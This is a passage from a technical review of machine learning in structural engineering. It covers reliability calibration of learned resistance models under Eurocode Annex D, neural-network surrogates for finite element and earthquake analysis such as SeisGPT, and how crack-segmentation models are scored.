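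The procedure is in Annex D of EN 1990, "Design assisted by testing". The formulas below come from *Eurocode* (2020), the draft of the second-generation standard that the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) circulated for comment. The current edition is EN 1990-1:2023 with a 2026 amendment, according to a list kept by LNEC, Portugal's national civil engineering laboratory. *The second generation Eurocodes* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), shows that Annex D keeps its title and subject, but designers should take the exact wording from the published text. In the UK, BSI treats the first generation as the applicable standards until 30 March 2028 unless the relevant authority decides otherwise.

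### From test results to a design value

The developers start with a resistance function, r_t = g(X), which turns a member's properties X into a theoretical strength. For a learned model, g is the trained program. They run it on the measured properties of every tested specimen, plot the measured strengths r_e against the predictions r_t, and look for systematic departures. Then they calculate a mean correction b:

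b = Σ(r_e × r_t) / Σ(r_t²)

This is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the origin. A b below 1 means that the model overestimates strength overall.

The scatter around that line comes next. For each test i, the developers calculate

δ_i = r_e,i / (b × r_t,i)

and take its natural logarithm. If s is the standard deviation of these logarithms, the scatter of the corrected ratio is

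V_δ = √(exp(s²) − 1)

V_δ is a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If it is too large for economical design, CEN suggests adding a missing input to the model or splitting the tests into subsets.

V_δ describes the model's error when it receives measured properties. A designer has only the specified properties, and the real concrete and steel will differ from them. The scatter that this causes in the prediction is V_rt:

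V_rt² ≈ Σ(∂g/∂X_i × σ_i)² / g(X_m)²

where X_m stands for the average inputs and σ_i is the standard deviation of input i. CEN advises taking σ_i from prior knowledge, because test specimens seldom vary in the way that real construction does. For small values, the two sources of scatter combine as

V_r² = V_δ² + V_rt²

With at least 100 tests and lognormal scatter, the design value is then

r_d = b × g(X_m) × exp(−3.04Q − 0.5Q²), where Q = √ln(V_r² + 1)

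The factor 3.04 is the Eurocode's target reliability index, 3.8, multiplied by 0.8, the share assigned to resistance. About 1 member in 850 is weaker than the design value r_d. Using 1.64 instead of 3.04 gives the characteristic value, which 5% of members fall below, and dividing the characteristic value by the design value gives the partial factor. With fewer than 100 tests, the model-error part of the calculation needs a larger factor, such as 3.44 for 30 tests or 4.51 for 10.

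In an invented example, a model predicts a punching strength of 500 kN for a slab with average properties. Comparison with 150 tests gives b = 0.97 and V_δ = 0.12, and the inputs add V_rt = 0.09. Then V_r = √(0.0144 + 0.0081) = 0.15 and Q = 0.149. The characteristic value is 0.97 × 500 × 0.774 = 376 kN, the design value is 0.97 × 500 × 0.628 = 305 kN, and the partial factor is 1.23.

### The cost of underestimating the scatter

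The design value depends heavily on V_r. It falls from 0.73 times the mean prediction when V_r is 10% to 0.46 times when V_r is 25%.

In another invented case, a developer estimates V_r at 10% using a random split, but the true figure for members unlike the training specimens is 25%. For a corrected prediction of 500 kN, the developer would publish a design value of 367 kN when it should be 229 kN. About 1 in 8 of these members would be weaker than the published value, instead of 1 in 850. Most of the weaker members would still stand, because loads seldom reach their own design values, but the resistance side of the calculation would have lost most of its margin.

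Annex D alone does not protect against this. CEN's text calls for a statistical check against "all available test data", which is reasonable for an equation with three or four coefficients and 200 tests. A boosted model with hundreds of trees can fit its training data so closely that its errors on those data are a poor guide to its errors on new members. The errors used to calculate V_δ should therefore come from grouped cross-validation, with whole laboratories or test series held out. If most of the error is an offset shared by all tests from the same laboratory, as Ali and Farghaly found for strengthened beams, the number of laboratories also matters more than the number of tests when choosing between a factor of 3.04 and a larger one.

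Strong specimens dominate the mean correction b, because its formula weights each test by the size of its prediction. For a model like that of Elbelacy and colleagues, which overestimated mainly the weaker slabs, b could be close to 1 and leave those slabs uncorrected. V_δ would not correct this either, because it measures scatter about the average logarithm, whatever that average is. The problem should be visible at the lower end of the plot of measured against predicted strength.

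### Nine models for headed studs

Degtyarev and Hicks (2022), in *Reliability-based design shear resistance of headed studs in solid slabs*, applied the whole procedure to nine kinds of learned model. Headed studs are short steel pins, welded to a steel beam and embedded in the concrete slab above, that make the beam and slab act together. Degtyarev and Hicks used data from 242 laboratory tests in normal-weight concrete and 90 in lightweight concrete, split at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.

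Eurocode 4 sets a partial factor of 1.25 for studs, so Degtyarev and Hicks calculated how far they had to scale down each model's prediction for 1.25 to be enough. For American practice, they also calculated resistance factors, which multiply the predicted strength. The table shows their results for normal-weight concrete.

| Model | Scatter against tests, V_δ | Scatter from inputs, V_rt | Eurocode reduction factor | US resistance factor (β = 4) |
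|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.067 | 0.081 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.066 | 0.091 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| LightGBM | 0.061 | 0.095 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 0.069 | 0.077 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| XGBoost | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.070 | 0.111 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Support vector machine | 0.075 | 0.142 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Neural network | 0.079 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
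| Single decision tree | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The models match the tests about equally well but differ much more in V_rt, which measures how much a prediction changes when the concrete or steel varies slightly. A single tree's prediction jumps at every cut, so a tiny change in diameter can shift it a lot. The formula for V_rt misses these jumps because it relies on the prediction's slope, which is zero between cuts and undefined at them. Degtyarev and Hicks avoided the problem by running each model on many randomly varied inputs. The American calculation instead uses fixed allowances for materials and dimensions, and gives all nine models practically the same factor.

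For certain studs, especially with XGBoost, some of the jumps lower the predicted strength as the concrete gets stronger. An engineer who specified stronger concrete for such a stud would get a lower design value. Degtyarev and Hicks attribute these drops to the small number of tests.

The calibration used all 242 tests, including the four-fifths used to train the models. CatBoost's root mean square error was 10.6 kN on the training tests and 14.8 kN on the rest. If V_δ were scaled up to match the error on the unseen tests, it would be about 0.085 instead of 0.067, and the design value would drop by about 4%. The drop is small because scatter in the inputs accounts for much of V_r. Holding out whole laboratories could have a larger effect, but the study doesn't test this.

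The worst result is more troubling, because in one test the stud carried only 66% of the strength CatBoost predicted. The other three boosted models had similar worst cases. If the ratio of measured to predicted strength followed a lognormal distribution with a scatter of 6.7%, a value of 0.66 would be about six standard deviations below the average and should almost never occur in 242 tests. Either something was wrong with that specimen or large overestimates are more common than a lognormal distribution implies. A design value that 1 member in 850 may fall below depends on the shape of this lower tail, which 242 tests are too few to establish.

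### Tested ranges, theory and retraining

Under Annex D, a result is valid only for the kinds of specimen and loading tested. Engineers need earlier test results or a theoretical basis to apply it more widely, and a forest of decision trees does not provide a theoretical basis. Degtyarev and Hicks therefore limit their models for normal-weight concrete to studs 16 to 25 mm in diameter, although the tested studs ranged from 12.7 to 31.8 mm. Only two tests used the largest size, and the LightGBM model predicted no gain in strength between 25 and 32 mm.

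Even with separate limits on each input, some combinations of inputs probably have no tests. The stud models have six inputs, so dividing each one into just "low" and "high" gives 64 combinations, with fewer than four tests per combination on average. The standard procedure also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, but the diameters of a stud and its weld collar increase together.

CEN adds that a design model should draw on theoretical considerations as well as observed behaviour. A model trained only on test results lacks the theoretical part. Developers can add it by choosing inputs based on mechanics, or by training a model to correct a mechanical formula instead of replacing it.

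Retraining is awkward because it can change every prediction, including those for members already designed. The values of b, V_δ and V_rt then belong to a model no longer in use, and someone has to repeat the calibration. Committees revise formulas as well. Slobbe (2022), in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, mentions that committees adjusted a coefficient in the shear formula for concrete to bring its reliability into line with other formulas. An engineer can see that change and rework an old design by hand, but with a retrained forest would have to keep both versions of the program and run the old design through each.

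### Prediction intervals and conformal prediction

Annex D gives one value of V_δ to every member in the database. Some models instead produce a separate range for each prediction, called a prediction interval, which is wider where tests are sparse. A 95% interval should contain the measured strength 95% of the time. With an ensemble of neural networks, for example, the spread of the networks' predictions can serve as a measure of uncertainty.

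These ranges are also predictions and can be wrong. *Predictions and Uncertainty Estimates of Reactor Pressure Vessel Steel Embrittlement* (2023) compared an ensemble's predicted errors with its actual errors. The actual errors grew about 25% faster than the predicted ones, but rescaling the predicted errors brought the two close to agreement.

Conformal prediction does that rescaling with a mathematical guarantee. The developers keep some tests, called calibration tests, out of training. For each one, they divide the measured strength by the predicted strength, then sort the ratios from lowest to highest. With 99 calibration tests, they take the fifth-lowest ratio. If it is 0.78, the lower bound for a new member's strength is 0.78 times its predicted strength.

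The new member's ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the sorted list, so the chance that it lies below the fifth-lowest is at most 5%. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors, though the bound is lower when the model is poor. The one condition is exchangeability, which means that swapping the new member with any calibration test would not change the probabilities.

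For structural design, the guarantee has four important limits:

- A 5% bound resembles a characteristic value, which needs at least 19 calibration tests. A bound that only 1 member in 850 falls below needs about 850. Few types of member have that many tests, let alone that many to spare from training, so engineers would still need a partial factor or an assumed distribution to reach a design value.
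- Exchangeability fails under distribution shift. A bound calibrated on laboratory slabs from the 1990s guarantees nothing about a corroded slab from the 1960s. Tests from the same laboratories as the training data cause a milder version of the problem, which developers can reduce by calibrating on whole laboratories that the model has never seen.
- The guarantee is an average over all members. If 92% of slabs have interior columns and the bound holds for 98% of those, it can hold for only 60% of the edge and corner slabs and still reach 95% overall. Separate calibration for each type solves this where there are enough tests.
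- Selection can also break it. An optimiser that searches thousands of layouts for the lightest one that passes will tend to pick members whose strength the model has overestimated.

### Other published calibrations

Several other groups have connected learned models to reliability targets, often using simulations instead of tests. In *Probabilistic resistance predictions of laterally restrained cellular steel beams*, Degtyarev, Hicks and colleagues (2024) trained a boosted model to predict the average and standard deviation of strength for each cellular beam, which has rows of round holes. They calibrated the model to European and American rules and noted that earlier learned models for these beams had no such calibration.

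Their data were 14,094 finite element simulations, which they had compared with ten physical tests and found to agree closely, with test-to-simulation ratios between 0.96 and 1.03. But the tested beams were smaller than the simulated ones and carried concentrated loads instead of uniform ones, and the team knew of no suitable tests for two of the failure modes. The model's standard deviations therefore describe variation among simulations, and the ten tests are the only evidence linking them to real beams.

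Ferreira, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Five Machine Learning Models Predicting the Global Shear Capacity*, obtained partial factors of 1.25 to 1.26 for cellular beams supporting precast hollow-core floor units. They used 240 simulations, checked against seven tests. Four of the tests were on cellular beams and three on beams with hollow-core units, so none covered the combination the model is for. Both teams present their tools as aids to preliminary design, a sensible limit.

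In *Machine Learning for Probabilistic Analysis of Concrete Structures*, Mellios and Spyridis (2025) applied a Gaussian process, a model that gives a spread with each prediction, to 501 laboratory punching tests. They split the tests at random and then computed the reliability index β for four slab designs. The learned model met the European reliability targets and was generally more economical than Eurocode 2, most clearly for thick slabs with shear reinforcement. However, those slabs had columns 600 mm wide, and the widest column in the tests was 520 mm, so the largest saving is for a case outside the data.

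Real thin shells buckle well below the theoretical load, so designers multiply that load by a knockdown factor. *A Hybrid Gaussian Process-Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework* (2026) derives such factors for spherical caps at reliability indices from 1 to 5 and finds them less conservative than Eurocode 3's at the same index. *A Physics-informed Neural Network Approach for Robust Buckling Load Prediction* (2026) does similar work for cones, assuming 15% scatter in radius and thickness. Both use the model's output as the actual resistance in the reliability calculation. Unless the model's own error enters separately, this amounts to using V_rt without V_δ, which makes β too high.

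No design code appears to have adopted a trained machine-learning model as a resistance formula. The Eurocodes are moving towards more use of computation, and a new part of Eurocode 3, published in 2025, covers design assisted by finite element analysis. A proposed further amendment, BSI's *EN 1990-1:2023/prA2 Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design*, would add provisions for numerical methods, including how to validate them, but doesn't mention machine learning.

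An equation found by machine would fit existing codes more easily. Before their work on the nine models, Degtyarev and Hicks, with Hajjar, used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula instead of growing trees, and calibrated the result to the Eurocodes. For studs in normal-weight concrete, the formula's scatter against tests is 13%, compared with about 15% for Eurocode 4 and 6.5% for CatBoost, whose figure includes its training data. The formula appears much less accurate than CatBoost, but a committee can revise it as easily as any existing code equation.

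## Neural networks in place of finite element analysis

The trained models for slabs, beams and studs predict resistance. To judge whether a member is safe, an engineer also needs the load effect, which usually comes from finite element analysis for anything more complicated than a single beam. A surrogate model trained on completed analyses can return a similar answer in a fraction of a second.

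For an elastic structure, which springs back when the load is removed, finite element software solves one set of linear equations:

K × u = F

F lists the loads at the joints, u lists the unknown displacements and K is the stiffness matrix, which describes how strongly each joint resists movement. Solving for u takes seconds for an ordinary building frame. A strong earthquake is much harder to analyse, because it cracks concrete and permanently stretches steel, so the stiffness changes as the building moves. The software has to advance in small time steps and correct its answer at each one until the forces balance. *Efficient Full-Range Nonlinear Analyses of Structural Systems Based on Heterogeneous Graph Learning* (Song, Wang and Fan, 2025) reports that this took one to three hours per earthquake record for a nine-storey concrete office building.

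A few such analyses are practical, but some studies need hundreds or thousands. To find the strongest earthquake a building can survive, engineers apply each earthquake record at increasing strengths until the building fails. With 22 records, ten strengths and two hours per run, that takes 18 days of computing for one building. A city-wide study repeats the work for every building, and an optimiser repeats it for every candidate design. *Systematic Mapping of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Finite-Element-Based Structural Engineering* identifies the equation-solving stage as the main bottleneck in nonlinear, dynamic and optimisation work.

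Building a surrogate takes computing time upfront. Song and colleagues ran 70 analyses of their office building to train and test a surrogate, and the analyses took ten computers about 64 hours. An engineer who needs only a dozen analyses of one building would finish sooner without a surrogate.

### Passing messages between joints

Ordinary neural networks take a fixed number of inputs, which suits a beam described by six dimensions but not frames with different numbers of joints. A graph neural network can handle such frames because it treats each one as a graph, usually with joints as nodes and beams and columns as edges.

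Each joint i starts with a list of numbers h_i, such as its coordinates, its supports and the loads on it. In each pass, every joint receives a message from each neighbour j and updates its own list:

m_ij = M(h_i, h_j)

new h_i = U(h_i, sum of all m_ij)

M and U are small neural networks, and the model uses the same M and U at every joint, so it can process a frame of any size. After the last pass, another small network turns each joint's list into a displacement, force or bending moment. In *Graph Neural Networks for Fast Structural Analysis to support Interactive Design Decision-Making*, Kuo, D'Acunto and Smith also give each edge the length and cross-section of its member.

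Information travels one edge per pass, so after three passes a joint's numbers depend only on what lies within three members of it. Wind on the roof of a 20-storey frame bends the columns at the bottom, but a model with three passes would predict the same bending there whatever the roof load, unless the inputs near those columns also include that load. Finite element analysis doesn't have this limit, because solving K × u = F accounts for the effect of every load on every joint at once.

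*StructGNN*, by Chou, Chang and colleagues, adds one extra node per storey to represent the rigid floor, which shortens the route from one side of the building to the other. It uses N + 1 passes for a building with N storeys. Chou, Chang and colleagues found that a fixed number was too many for short buildings or too few for tall ones. Too many passes tend to make all the nodes' numbers alike, which is called over-smoothing. *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) reduces over-smoothing by adding each node's earlier numbers back in after a pass.

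Two studies tested such models on buildings taller than any in their training data. Chou and colleagues trained on frames of 2 to 6 storeys, where accuracy was over 99%, and got about 95% on frames of 7 to 9 storeys. Kuo and colleagues trained on buildings of 6 to 20 storeys under wind and tested on 21 to 25 storeys:

| Predicted quantity | Average error, 6–20 storeys | Average error, 21–25 storeys |
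|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 8.0% | 9.7% |
| Shear force | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Bending moment | 10.0% | 12.0% |

The errors grow only moderately, much less than a random forest's would outside its range. But both studies cover elastic frames under static load, and the taller buildings in Kuo and colleagues' test have the same range of floor areas, proportions and member sizes as the shorter ones. The results may not carry over to a frame with a large floor opening or a missing column. The gain in speed is also less valuable for elastic analysis. Kuo and colleagues cut the time per building from 21 seconds to 0.07, which matters to a designer trying hundreds of layouts but hardly at all to someone checking one.

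### Training on the beam equation

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) has the equations of mechanics built into its training, so it needs few solved examples or none. Consider a beam of length L built into a wall at each end. Its deflection w at position x, under a load of q per metre, obeys

EI × w'''' = q

where E is the stiffness of the material, I describes the size and shape of the cross-section, and w'''' is the fourth derivative of w. The walls prevent the ends from moving or rotating, so both w and the slope w' are zero there.

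The network takes x and returns w. Since it is a smooth formula, software can differentiate it exactly. Training then reduces this loss:

loss = average of [EI × w''''(x_i) − q(x_i)]² + λ × [w(0)² + w(L)² + w'(0)² + w'(L)²]

The first part is the average of the squared residuals at sample points x_i, where the residual is the amount by which the network violates the beam equation. The second part, weighted by λ, measures how far the network violates the conditions at the walls. If the network satisfied the equation everywhere and the wall conditions exactly, it would give the exact deflection.

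In practice, training stops at a small loss, and the error in stress can still be large. Bending stress is proportional to the bending moment, which depends on the second derivative w''. Suppose an 8-metre steel beam has EI = 40,000 kN·m² and carries 10 kN per metre. The true moment at each wall is qL²/12 = 53 kN·m. Suppose also that the network satisfies the beam equation and every boundary condition except one, giving a slope of 0.001 instead of zero at the left wall. With λ = 1, this error adds one millionth to the loss, but it changes the moment at that wall by 4EI × 0.001 / L = 20 kN·m, so the stress there is wrong by 38%.

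A larger λ would help, and developers can also write the network's formula so that the wall conditions always hold. In their review of the method in structural mechanics, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Thawon, Vo and colleagues (2026) count this among the main recent advances. Such a formula does not help with loads that fall between the sample points. If the only load on a beam is a wheel that presses on 100 mm between two sample points, a network that predicts no deflection has a loss of zero.

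Surrogates trained only on displacements can also turn a small displacement error into a large stress error. Suppose a beam on simple supports bends into a single smooth arc, and the surrogate adds a ripple of five half-waves that is 1% as high as the arc. The displacement at midspan is wrong by only 1%. Bending stress depends on the second derivative of displacement, though, and differentiating twice multiplies the ripple by 5² = 25 relative to the arc, so the stress there is wrong by 25%. A physics-informed loss would penalise this ripple heavily, because the beam equation uses the fourth derivative, which multiplies the ripple by 625.

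*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Graph Neural Networks and Physics Informed Learning* (2025) trained graph networks on finite element results for steel I-beams and found that adding the equations of elasticity to the training improved predictions for new cases. It recommends training on data first and adding the equations afterwards. *A Dual-Graph Spatiotemporal GNN Surrogate for Nonlinear Response Prediction* (2026) describes a model for concrete beams that predicts the displacements of the nodes and uses a separate graph of the finite elements to predict stress. The model runs about 100 times faster than nonlinear analysis.

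Purely physics-informed networks have had less success with whole structures. *FE reduced-order model-informed neural operator* reports that they are not accurate enough and train slowly when applied directly to structural vibration. Thawon and colleagues add that results are sensitive to the network's layout and starting values, and that experimental validation is still lacking. *A Theory-Driven Model for Elastic Analysis of Structural Systems* (2024) describes a graph network for frames that was trained without any solved examples, but it handles only elastic behaviour, where ordinary analysis is already fast.

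### Earthquake response of 943 concrete buildings

Song and colleagues addressed the nonlinear problem, which is slow to solve. In their model, a graph network encodes the building, and a transformer, the type of network used in language models, converts the ground motion into a displacement history for every node.

The model was first trained on 50 earthquake records for a nine-storey office building, with 10 more records used to choose settings and 10 to test it. Its accuracy on the test records was 97.5%, measured as one minus the ratio of the error to the response. A prediction took several seconds instead of one to three hours, which is about 1,000 times faster. The test result shows that the model can handle new earthquakes, but it was trained and tested on the same building.

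For the harder test, the model was trained on 942 real engineering projects with ten earthquake records each. Average accuracy was 95.4% for sideways displacement and for drift, the movement of one floor relative to the next, at the point of greatest response. The two examples shown are a regular eight-storey building and an irregular four-storey one whose layout differs from the training data. The model captured the second building's asymmetry, but one example can't show how often it would fail on unusual shapes.

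One concern is that the model makes only three passes. Its graph treats members as nodes too, so a message needs two passes to get from one joint to the next, and a joint receives information from little more than one storey away. Weakening a ground-floor column would change how the roof of a real building moves, but with this design it would not change the predicted movement unless one of the roof joint's own inputs also changed. The high average accuracy may come partly from the joint coordinates and floor numbers among the inputs, which let the model predict how a typical building moves at a given height. That would work less well for a building with one unusually weak storey, which is a dangerous defect in an earthquake.

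The team also trained the model on part of a building and used it to predict the rest. Accuracy was about 90% when the training data was 10 to 20% of the points, spread throughout the structure, and generally lower when the training points were all near the top or all near the bottom.

### SeisGPT and its two million analyses

A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and adapted to many tasks. SeisGPT, from Tongji University in Shanghai, is a foundation model for building response. Meng, Zhou and colleagues, in *A Physics-Informed Foundation Model for Real-Time High-Fidelity Structural Dynamics*, trained it on about two million nonlinear analyses of 270,694 building models. AI programs generated 270,000 of these models, and the other 694 are finite element models of real buildings.

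SeisGPT starts from a simplified calculation. Software applies a unit force to each floor of the building's finite element model and uses the resulting displacements to work out a small stiffness matrix K with one row per floor. It then solves

M × a + C × v + K × u = −M × a_g

where M holds the floor masses, C the damping and a_g the ground acceleration, and a, v and u are the acceleration, velocity and displacement of the floors relative to the ground. This gives a rough response, which a graph network and a transformer refine. The user therefore still has to build a finite element model.

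On 3,000 generated buildings held back from training, the average displacement error was between 4 and 6% of each floor's peak displacement. The corresponding figure for acceleration was 2 to 3%. A later version of the model gave these errors on 65 of the real-building models, according to the reviewers' reports and replies in *Peer Review File* (2026):

| Training data | Displacement error | Acceleration error |
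|---|---|---|
| Real-building models only | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Generated buildings only | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Generated buildings, then real-building models | 6.4% | 2.0% |

The generated buildings clearly help. The preprint mislabeled this comparison, so training without the generated buildings appeared to work best. The team corrected the labels after a reviewer noticed the error.

These percentages average the error over the whole record, including quiet periods. If strong shaking lasts for a quarter of the record and nearly all the error occurs then, an average error of 4% means about 16% during that time. Song and colleagues found the opposite in their office building, with better accuracy at the peaks, so engineers need to see the error in the peak itself.

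The best evidence on severe damage comes from a test that Meng and colleagues added for the reviewers. They applied 22 earthquake records at increasing strengths to the 65 real-building models and noted the strength at which drift crossed the thresholds for slight, moderate, extensive and complete damage. SeisGPT's median error in predicting that strength was 9% for slight damage and 12 to 13% for the other three. The test stops where the finite element analysis itself breaks down, so it covers behavior up to, but not including, collapse.

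SeisGPT's speed advantage is less in doubt. The preprint reported a speed-up of 40,000 times, but it ran SeisGPT on a graphics processor and finite element analysis on an ordinary one, which a reviewer called unfair. In the revised comparison, both use a graphics processor, and SeisGPT is still thousands of times faster, taking 0.39 seconds for 1,000 time steps against roughly 2,200 to 14,600 seconds for finite element analysis.

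How well the model generalises is harder to tell. The team picked the test buildings at random, so they came from the same generator as the training buildings, and that generator was trained on only about 200 architectural drawings. Height also depends on structural type in the generated data. Frames have 1 to 10 storeys, frames combined with walls have 11 to 20, and wall buildings have 10 to 30. The data therefore include 15-storey buildings and frames, but no 15-storey frames without walls. As with the slotted steel channels, a random split can't show how the model would perform on such a building. Accuracy also fell when the time step differed much from the 0.02 seconds used in training. In their replies, Meng and colleagues accept that transfer between structures is still limited, and they restrict the model to multistorey buildings with distinct floors, which excludes churches and bell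 towers.

In one test with physical measurements, a variant of SeisGPT used the displacement recorded halfway up a one-tenth-scale model of a 43-storey building on a shaking table to reconstruct the movement at ten other sensors. It was more accurate than finite element analysis. But the test covered only one specimen, and the variant had part of the measured response as an input.

An engineer can also adapt SeisGPT to a specific building by running a few full analyses of that building. In tests on the 65 real-building models, adapting it with one analysis reduced the error by about 10%, and using nine reduced it by 53%. Each adaptation took about 20 seconds.

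### Checking a prediction

Checking a solution takes much less computing than finding one. For an elastic structure, software can multiply the stiffness matrix by the predicted displacements and compare the result with the loads:

r = F − K × u

Each entry of the residual r is an unbalanced force or moment at a joint, and all of them are zero for the exact solution. The test is demanding because a small error in displacement can mean a large error in force. A concrete column 500 mm square and 3 metres tall, with E = 30,000 newtons per square millimetre, shortens by 0.1 mm under 250 kN, so a surrogate that gets the shortening wrong by 0.1 mm gets the force wrong by 250 kN, the weight of about 25 tonnes. A simpler version uses only the predicted forces and checks that the reactions at the foundations add up to the total load.

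In an earthquake, the forces must balance in the same way at every time step, with inertia and damping included. The resistance of cracked concrete depends on everything that has happened to it, so the software has to follow the material through the whole predicted movement. This takes more computation than one multiplication but avoids the repeated corrections of a full analysis.

SeisGPT predicts only the movement of whole floors, so an engineer can't use it to check individual joints. Separate networks predict displacement and acceleration, so an engineer can check one against the other. Differentiating the displacement twice and adding the ground acceleration should reproduce the predicted acceleration, apart from numerical noise. A larger mismatch would reveal an error, but agreement would be weaker evidence that the predictions are correct, because both networks learned from the same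 analyses.

In the beam built into two walls, the faulty network's solution satisfied the beam equation exactly, so its forces balanced the load everywhere. The moment at the left wall was still off by 38%, because the solution let the beam rotate at a wall that should have held it fixed. An engineer therefore has to check the supports and the fit between members as well as equilibrium. For ductile structures, plasticity theory offers some protection: if a set of forces balances the loads and no member exceeds its strength, the structure can carry those loads. This doesn't apply to brittle failures, such as punching, or to buckling.

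None of these checks reveals a mistake in the finite element model itself, such as a missing load, because they use the matrix K and the loads F from that model.

The most dependable check is to run a full analysis of the governing cases, the ones that decide the design. However, the surrogate may have ranked the cases wrongly. Suppose it predicts a drift of 1.00% for the worst of 200 cases, and the true value is always within 10% of the prediction. The true drift in that case could be as low as 0.90%. A case with a predicted drift of 0.82% could also reach 0.90%, so the engineer should analyse every case predicted above about 0.82%. Analysing a random sample of the remaining cases would test whether the 10% figure holds for this building.

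### Averages and single peaks

A regional risk study produces a total or an average over many structures, so individual errors can partly cancel. If a surrogate's errors for individual bridges are independent and have a scatter of 20%, the error in the average over 1,000 bridges is about 0.6%. *Physics-enhanced machine learning surrogate modelling* (2026) describes a surrogate for regional studies of bridges, with 90% accuracy and a 300-fold speed-up.

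However, shared errors don't cancel. If the surrogate underestimates every bridge's movement by 10%, the average is also 10% too low. Random errors can also distort the estimated chance of damage, because they push some predictions across a damage threshold. *A physics-informed transformer framework* (2026) corrects for this in a model of piled foundations. Even after the correction, its estimates of seismic risk differed from finite element results by up to about 2.3% in the New Madrid region of the central United States and by 4 to 15% around Coos Bay, Oregon. A surrogate that works well for earthquakes in one region therefore needs to be tested again before it is used in another.

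Errors are more tolerable in early design because an engineer will still fully analyse the chosen layout. *Learning to simulate and design for structural engineering* (2020) used a graph network at this stage to help a second network choose beam and column sizes. The graph network was 1,900 times faster than the commercial program Autodesk RSA, with 97% accuracy.

The final design of a single building depends on its largest drift or bending moment, and an error in that value isn't offset by errors elsewhere. If a surrogate's typical error is 12%, a predicted drift 5% below the limit can't establish that the building meets it. The same applies after an earthquake, when an official must decide whether people can go back inside. SeisGPT could help rank buildings so that inspectors first visit those most likely to be damaged, which is advisory use. Reopening a building based only on SeisGPT's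 prediction would be unchecked use.

Practical applications so far are mostly in early design. The Norwegian mapping describes an industry project for steel portal frames, the usual structure of warehouses, in which a model learned the stiffness of components and connections from detailed finite element analyses. Engineers can then use those stiffnesses in a simpler structural model and analyse it conventionally, so the AI supplies only one input. Kuo and colleagues built their network into a prototype for Rhino, a widely used design program, that shows displacements as the user changes the building. They intend the prototype mainly for students.

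## Finding cracks and other damage in images

A finite element model usually describes a structure as it was designed. Concrete cracks and steel corrodes over the years, so an engineer assessing an old bridge also needs to know its present condition. Inspectors have traditionally visited the bridge and looked for damage. Many now also take photographs, sometimes with a drone, and researchers have trained neural networks to find damage in these images.

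### From photograph to condition rating

The simplest networks only detect whether a photograph contains a crack, or draw a box around it. Engineers also want to know the crack's length and width, so much of the research uses segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel as crack or background to form a mask. *Deep Learning for Crack Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. The network first shrinks the image in steps, so that each number it computes covers a larger area, which helps it separate cracks from shadows and joints. It then enlarges the result to recover the crack's outline.

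Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Inspect Any Crack*, continue from the mask to a severity score. Their software works in four steps:

1. It thins the mask to a centreline one pixel wide.
2. At each point on the centreline, it finds the distance to the nearest background pixel. Twice that distance is the crack's width in pixels.
3. It multiplies the width by the ground sampling distance (GSD), the length on the concrete that one pixel covers.
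4. It combines the largest width with the area over which the crack spreads.

The GSD follows from the geometry of the camera:

GSD = pixel size on the sensor × distance to the concrete / focal length

With a phone held 20 cm from the concrete, one pixel covers 0.072 mm, so a crack seven pixels wide is about 0.5 mm wide. The severity score is

score = 100 × W / (W + 0.5) × (1 + ρ) / 2

where W is the largest width in millimetres and ρ is the share of the photograph that the crack network spans. A score up to 20 is low, and one above 40 is critical.

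The inspection manual of the Canadian province of Ontario classes any crack over 1.0 mm as "wide", its top class, but an isolated crack has to reach about 2.0 mm to score 40. A 1.6 mm crack in the tests came out as medium. The score also depends on how far the camera is from the crack. A branching crack in the tests spanned 38% of its photograph and scored 58.7. From twice as far away, it would span about 10% and score about 47, even if the software measured the same width.

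A crack score also covers much less than a condition rating. US inspectors rate a bridge's deck, superstructure and substructure from 0 to 9, based on each part's structural capacity and the damage they find. The rating depends on where a crack is, what caused it and what the cracked member does. Rostami and colleagues' score covers only crack width and spread, and they leave direction and pattern to future work.

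### What a pixel score measures

Developers compare the model's mask with one drawn by a person. Suppose a photograph of a million pixels shows a wide crack covering 18,000 pixels and a fine one covering 2,000. The model marks 17,000 pixels of the wide crack, misses the fine crack completely and marks 1,000 background pixels as crack. That gives 17,000 true positives (TP), 1,000 false positives (FP) and 3,000 false negatives (FN).

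| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: the share of marked pixels that are crack | TP / (TP + FP) | 94% |
| Recall: the share of crack pixels that the model marked | TP / (TP + FN) | 85% |
| F1: a balance of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 89% |
| Intersection over union (IoU): the overlap of the two masks divided by their combined area | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 81% |

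These scores look good even though the model missed one of the two cracks. Finding every pixel of the fine crack it missed would have raised F1 only from 89% to 95%. Plain accuracy, the share of all pixels labeled correctly, is even less useful, because here it is 99.6% despite the missed crack.

A pixel score gives longer cracks more weight, but a shorter crack that the model misses may be more dangerous. *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. A 1-inch crack in a welded joint can be more critical than a 3-inch crack in the web of a girder if the weld is in the tension flange of a girder whose fracture could bring down the bridge, and the web belongs to one of several girders.

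A low score can also mislead. In some datasets, people marked only the crack's centreline, one pixel wide. If a model marks a band three pixels wide centred on that line, its recall is 100%, but its precision is 33% and its F1 is 50%. If it marks a one-pixel line one pixel to the side, its F1 is zero. An inspector would be happy with either result. For safety, a more useful measure would be the share of whole cracks found, grouped by width and location, together with the number of false alarms.

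### Photographs from new places

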